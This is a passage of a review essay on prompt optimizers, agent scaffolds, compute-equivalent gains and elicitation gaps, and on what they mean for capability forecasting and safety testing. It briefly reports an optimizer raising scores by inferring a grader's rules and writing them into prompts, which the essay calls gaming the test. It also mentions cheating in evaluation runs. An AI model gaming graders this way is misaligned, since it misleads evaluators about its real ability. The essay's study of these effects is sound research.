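Later tests have mostly reproduced GEPA's gains but cast doubt on whether it needs to be so complex. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Bohe Chen (2026) reran the six benchmarks on GPT-4.1 mini, and GEPA raised the average from 50.2% to 61.1%. A much simpler method also reached 61.1%, with 55% fewer rollouts. It shows a model a few random training examples, asks it to write a prompt, and scores that prompt on validation tasks. It repeats these steps without examining failed runs and keeps the best prompt.

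Although the two methods tied overall, GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and almost 5 higher on LiveBench-Math, while the simpler method won on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench. These were single runs, and Chen raised the simple method's HoVer budget from 620 rollouts to 7,068 after a weak first result.

*Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) replaced GEPA's search with a single agent that inspects failures, edits prompts and undoes changes that don't help. The agent matched or beat GEPA on most of six benchmarks with two to seven times fewer rollouts. The researchers work at UiPath, an automation company, and were testing their own method, but they averaged five runs and reported the uncertainty. When GPT-5 wrote the prompts, GEPA's 95% interval on AIME ran from 40.7% to 50.7%, wide enough that a single run could rank two optimizers in the wrong order.

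When they removed the agent's tools for inspecting failures, it remained competitive on the public benchmarks but fell well behind on specialized business tasks. They suspect that GPT-5 had already learned enough about the public benchmarks to write good prompts without seeing what went wrong. If so, the tie Chen reported may overstate how well simple methods work on unfamiliar tasks.

Stronger models leave less for an optimizer to fix, but optimizers can still help. In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) gave several optimizers equal rollouts on four code-writing benchmarks with GPT-5. GEPA beat the starting prompt on all four, by 2.2 to 7.4 points, although their own method did better. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), GEPA improved six of eight models on chess puzzles, while MIPROv2 made results worse more often than not.

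*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) found no significant gain from any of four kinds of optimizer on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model. On GPT-6, GEPA raised the score on a financial analysis task from 0.70 to 0.89, partly by inferring the grader's rules from feedback and adding them to the prompt. Adding these rules is gaming the test unless they describe what users want. The paper attributes about a quarter of the gain to them, but it reports a total gain of 0.14, while its scores differ by 0.19. The default test set had only 20 examples, so the result is suggestive at best.

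Yang and Li argue that a better prompt can fix misunderstandings about format and instructions but can't supply missing knowledge. Two other results fit this. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of math problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, largely through a prompt telling the model to give only the final answer in the expected format. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that GEPA did not bring Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, up to the level of frontier models at checking citations.

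Validation scores are a poor guide to these gains, because an optimizer that tries many prompts on a few examples will probably find one that happens to suit them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this with a small model that rewrote its own prompts. When the model selected prompts on 16 examples, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on new examples changed by −2.2 and 0 points. With 256 examples, the reported gains were smaller and mostly real. GEPA's published results don't have this flaw, because they come from separate test sets.

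Evidence is mixed on whether optimized prompts transfer between models. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 mini by 9 points. But *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested four prompts, three of them from GEPA, that had significantly helped one model on its weakest group of examples. None of the gains held on two other models, and some became significant losses. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) also found that GEPA's prompts did not transfer reliably. A developer who changes models will probably need to run the optimizer again.

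### Choosing models and giving credit to components

Developers can choose the model for each module as well as its prompt. A system with six modules and ten available models has a million possible assignments. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMSelector, which searches these assignments one module at a time.

The paper's clearest example is a system that finds one row in a long table and then solves the small problem written there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the row but got the problem wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could solve the problem but had trouble finding the row. No single model scored above 30% on the whole task, but using Claude for the first step and Gemini for the second scored 100%.

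A search that uses only the final score can miss this combination. Suppose GPT-4o mini handles both steps. If Claude replaces it in the first step, the system finds the right row but still gives the wrong answer, so the score stays the same and the search rejects the change. LLMSelector avoids this by having another model judge each module's work separately.

LLMSelector beat the best single model by 5 to 9 points on four established benchmarks. Its larger gains, of 56 and 70 points, were on two synthetic datasets. It also beat MIPROv2 on all six, but MIPROv2 used only GPT-4o, while LLMSelector could choose among ten models.

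*Optimas* (2025) applies the same idea more widely. It learns a separate reward for each component and keeps these local rewards aligned with the overall goal, so that improving one component should improve the whole system. Developers can then tune each component with a method that suits it, such as fine-tuning one model and rewriting another's prompt. Optimas outperformed strong baselines on five tasks.

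FrugalGPT uses a cascade to reduce cost. A cheap model answers first, and a more expensive one takes over if the answer doesn't look good enough. If the cheap model costs 1 cent per query, the expensive one costs 20, and the system accepts 70% of the cheap answers, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 cents. The saving is only worthwhile if the system judges the cheap answers well, because the user receives every wrong answer it accepts.

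### Are modular programs too rigid for agents?

A developer using DSPy decides in advance which modules exist and what passes between them. That suits a workflow, but nobody can predict what an agent repairing a large program will need at each step. A critic can fairly object that tuning the prompts of fixed modules leaves out much of what makes such an agent succeed, including what it remembers and when it checks its work.

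The usual reply is that DSPy modules sit inside ordinary Python code, which can contain loops and conditions, and that DSPy has included a tool-using agent as a standard module since 2023. Two rounds of bootstrapping raised that agent's score from 20% to 39% on the multi-search questions with GPT-3.5, but the fixed two-search program reached 49% on the same development set. When Dumitrescu and colleagues optimized the prompts of agents in UiPath's business tasks, those agents mostly improved too.

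This reply shows that prompt optimization can help agents, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The Fermat project overcame its early failures with a new platform for organizing the work, a change that no prompt optimizer could have made.

DSPy has still influenced research. Teams at UiPath and Microsoft Research use its optimizers as standard baselines, and Meta's tool for adapting prompts to its Llama models includes MIPROv2. These examples are better evidence of influence among researchers than of how many companies run DSPy programs in their products.

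### Optimizing the whole scaffold

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, including Khattab, 2026) lets the optimizer rewrite the control logic too. Each candidate is a Python program that controls the prompts, retrieval, memory and order of steps. A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, reads the code, scores and complete records of earlier candidates, then writes new ones. A typical run tests about 60 candidates in a few hours.

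On the text classification tasks used for the search, the best candidate scored 56.7% when the agent could read the complete records, 41.3% when it saw only code and scores, and 38.7% when it saw code, scores and summaries. On separate test questions, the chosen scaffold averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed scaffold.

The other results are less striking. On olympiad-level mathematics, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems scored 4.7 points higher than no retrieval, averaged across five models, but only 1.3 points higher than ordinary keyword search. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, Meta-Harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, while the hand-built scaffold Terminus-KIRA scored 74.7%, a difference of about one and a half tasks. Meta-Harness had also searched on the same 89 tasks used to score it.

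*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve tasks and edit its own scaffold. The model performed comparably to Meta-Harness on text classification without a frontier model to write the code.

In the GPT-5 test by Lu and colleagues, Meta-Harness scored below the starting prompt on two of the four coding benchmarks, while GEPA improved on all four. They acknowledge that their fixed budgets may have limited methods that benefit from longer searches. Meta-Harness may be one of these, since it searches over far more possible changes than an optimizer that edits only prompts. This also gives it more ways to break a system that already works.

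## What the argument means for measuring and forecasting capabilities

If the best results come from systems, a forecast based only on the size of training runs will miss some progress, and a test score will describe a model and its scaffold together. The premise comes from the 2024 post, in which Zaharia and colleagues argued that redesigning a system can improve results faster and more cheaply than a larger training run. But they were advising developers, and the conclusions about forecasting and safety testing came mainly from other researchers.

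Before the Berkeley post appeared, Davidson, Denain and colleagues pointed out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that forecasters had studied the inputs to training but paid little attention to what developers do with a model afterwards. They collected examples of improvements made after a model's initial training, including tools, prompting methods, agent scaffolds and fine-tuning, and tried to measure them all in one unit.

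### Converting a technique into training compute

Ten more points on a math test and ten more on a trivia quiz may not represent the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated how many times more training compute would raise performance as much as a given technique does. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
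2. Measure the score p\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p\* without the technique.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Step 3 is the hard one because few people can afford to train a series of large models. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments. They looked for cases where a small model using the technique beat a larger model without it. For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, helped by a verifier that rated 100 candidate answers, outscored the 175-billion-parameter version on math word problems. The larger version took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. This method usually gives a lower bound, since the small model might also have beaten an even larger model.

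One example is LATS, an agent scaffold that has a model write code, test it, reflect on the failures and try several approaches. GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-4 had used an estimated ten times more training compute, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS tried 5 options at each of up to 8 stages and called the model twice for each option, which made it about 80 times as expensive to run as a single answer.

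A model trained with ten times the compute is typically about three times as large, because developers also increase the training data. Each call therefore costs roughly three times as much, not 80 times as much. With millions of problems to solve, the larger model would probably be cheaper.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. When a technique required fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and are no longer current. They also cover more than compound systems, because some techniques, such as fine-tuning on cleaner data, change only the model's weights.

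Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Where they could find no suitable pair of models, they assumed that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. In one case, 200 times more compute had added 20 points, so they estimated that an 8-point improvement was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more compute. The same assumption gave LATS a gain of about 400 on the multi-search questions of HotpotQA, which they called very uncertain because it used only two data points. It also gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a hard math test, mostly because extra training improved scores on that test very little. For an agent that does something no bare model can do, such as browsing the web, C′ doesn't exist.

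The gain can also change with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique worth 1.1 times the compute in a small training run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when developers combine techniques, so multiplying the individual gains could overstate the total. They still thought the estimates were informative as a group, and concluded that cheap techniques could match a ten- or hundredfold increase in training compute.

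### A one-time gain or a faster trend

Training methods are also improving quickly, which makes a tenfold gain less remarkable than it sounds. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a score depends on the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. They then compared capability with training compute. According to a summary of the same name by Epoch AI, the research group that led the work, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

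If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold gain equals ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years of progress. This figure is sensitive to the rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year, at which the gain would equal 2.1 years of progress. It proposes a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, at which the gain would equal seven to ten months.

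If every developer adopted a scaffold worth a tenfold gain this year and nobody ever improved on it, each new capability would arrive 1.3 years earlier than it otherwise would have, and the lead would still be 1.3 years a decade later. The line on the graph would move up but keep the same slope, because the growth rate changes only if scaffolds keep improving. If their contribution doubled every year, it would overtake the one-time gain during the fourth year and continue to grow.

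Davidson and colleagues expected both one-time and continuing gains. Majority voting may be a one-time gain, since it is an obvious trick and there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. Tools and agent designs had already improved several times, and LATS had beaten earlier agents. It is much harder to establish whether that improvement has continued at a steady rate.

Forecasters risk counting scaffold improvements twice. Ho and colleagues note that the outside test results in their data generally don't use the same scaffold for different models. If testers gave newer models better scaffolds, some of the sixfold rate already comes from scaffolds, and adding a separate trend for them will count that part again. The same risk applies to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which models AI progress as a function of training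 compute and algorithms. Scaffolds would have to count as algorithms in that model, although improving one doesn't require a large training run.

Capability trends sometimes change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so training is the more obvious explanation, but the timing alone can't rule out that scaffolds contributed.

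In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, and Kaplan said that public estimates have typically been too high. This strongly supports the view that training compute alone is a poor guide to progress, but it gives much weaker support to the argument for scaffolds, because better training methods are algorithmic progress too.

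Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies pace development partly by limiting pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan warned that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It doesn't depend on the scaffold either, so a company could stay within such a limit while its systems became more capable.

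### Four measurements from 2026

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scores in a test and what it could score with a better scaffold. Researchers can't measure it exactly because they don't know the best possible scaffold, but they can swap scaffolds and see how much the score changes.

In February 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked whether its own scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop of acting and observing. It ran GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and Triframe, which proposes several actions at each step and rates them.

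Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, was significantly better than the one it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. METR's versions of the two products were still rough, and GPT-5 with Codex sometimes wrote to a user who didn't exist. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a model that might suit Codex better.

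*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. GAIA is a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace, an independent researcher, registered his predictions in advance and ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, three times each. The scaffolds were ReAct, one with a planner, an actor and a rater working in turn, and one that wrote a complete plan before carrying it out. The table gives accuracy on the 86 harder questions, in percent, excluding runs that hit a particular software error.

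| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Difference between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 4 |

The largest gap, 28 points, is between ReAct and planner-actor-rater with Opus. But the ReAct scaffold had a web browser instead of web search and lacked a text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and their scores with Opus differed by only about a point.

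Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software couldn't read, which ended 43 of the 258 Opus runs with planner-actor-rater and none with ReAct. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out assumes they would have gone about as well as the rest, which may be too generous if they involved harder questions. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the planning scaffolds may have supplied some planning that the models would normally do themselves.

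Starace had predicted smaller gaps between scaffolds for stronger models. On the easier questions, the largest gap did fall, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder ones it did not shrink reliably, at 26, 22 and 28 points. However, the large gaps for Sonnet and Opus appear only in comparisons with ReAct. When the tools were the same, only Haiku was very sensitive to the scaffold. The experiment is good evidence that changing the scaffold and tools together can change a score substantially, but weak evidence that strong models remain sensitive to the scaffold alone.

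Cost can vary far more than accuracy. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed a public leaderboard that records the accuracy and price of 18 models on several agent benchmarks. In the strongest cases, replacing a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100, which they compare with roughly two years of falling prices. Differences between scaffolds also explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than differences between models did.

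These results depend heavily on the one general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline, and the specialized scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues also had too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds have been improving. Their more immediately useful finding is that any two models had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed on GAIA.

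*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. But one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Each scaffold also tended to fail in the same distinctive way with both models, which suggests that the scaffold caused those failures.

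### Why the measurements differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different baselines. METR was trying to beat scaffolds it already used for serious testing, while Gundlach and colleagues started from a general-purpose scaffold that fitted some tasks badly. A poor fit can greatly lower a model's score. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that some models often failed to call the tools in their scaffold. They measured 33% for a DeepSeek model on a set of software problems, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a custom scaffold raised the score less, from 62.3% to 70.2%.

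The tasks differ too. METR's are mainly software work, so a model that can run shell commands already has most of what it needs. GAIA questions often depend on finding something on the web, so replacing a browser with a search tool can matter a lot.

The measured accuracy gap between two scaffolds can depend on the token budget. Suppose one scaffold needs 100,000 tokens to solve a problem and another needs 4 million. Both solve it with a limit of 8 million tokens, so the accuracy gap is zero, but only the first solves it with a limit of 1 million. METR's budgets were high, so its test could easily have missed a large difference in efficiency.

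A small gain in accuracy can also equal a large saving in cost. If every tenfold increase in spending adds 4 points, a scaffold that scores 8 points higher than another at the same price could match the other's accuracy at a hundredth of the price. For the same reason, when extra training adds little, even a small improvement can count as an enormous compute-equivalent gain.

Evaluators therefore have to decide what a score is for. Gundlach and colleagues recommend using the scaffold that customers will use to predict ordinary performance. To find a model's maximum capability, they recommend trying several scaffolds and reporting the best score. Safety evaluators usually need the maximum.

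### What follows for safety testing

Suppose a company tests whether a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack, finds that it can't, and releases it. Six months later, somebody builds a better scaffold for it. The weights are the same, but the new system may be able to carry out the attack.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test dangerous capabilities with the best available tools and scaffolds, and treat the results as a lower bound on what the model could do later. The bound holds only if the test is sound, because leaked answers or cheating can raise a score above the model's real ability. Concerns like this led METR to scan its runs for cheating.

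One response is to add a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and treated a threshold as reached when the model passed half of the tasks.

The size of the buffer should depend on the likely elicitation gap. If a company considers 60% on some test dangerous and expects a better scaffold to add 28 points, it should act at 32%. If it expects 8 points, it can wait until 52%. A buffer that is too large will restrict many harmless models, and one that is too small will fail when a better scaffold appears.

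Monitoring can reduce the need for a buffer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous uses and block them, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. Laws that apply only to large training runs don't cover scaffolds, which many more people can afford to build than can afford to train a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues add that companies may need to protect scaffolds from theft. A stolen scaffold that works with any model could improve many models at once, while one tuned to a single model is much less useful without that model's weights.

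### The case that the gap is small

The best argument against large buffers is that competent evaluators have already closed most of the gap. METR's scaffolds are fairly simple and not tuned to any one company's models, yet two heavily developed commercial products failed to beat them. METR's earlier tests with other Claude and OpenAI models found no major improvement either. The small differences between Starace's two planning scaffolds with Sonnet and Opus also fit this view, as does mini-SWE-agent's strong performance against more elaborate coding scaffolds.

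This argument is persuasive for accuracy on tasks like METR's, with a large budget and the scaffolds that existed at the time. It suggests that an evaluator with a well-tested scaffold shouldn't add 28 points to every score. But it doesn't cover cost, and a 40-fold saving could matter a great deal to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets. It also doesn't cover new tools or much larger projects, and none of the four measurements involved a task on the scale of the Fermat proof.
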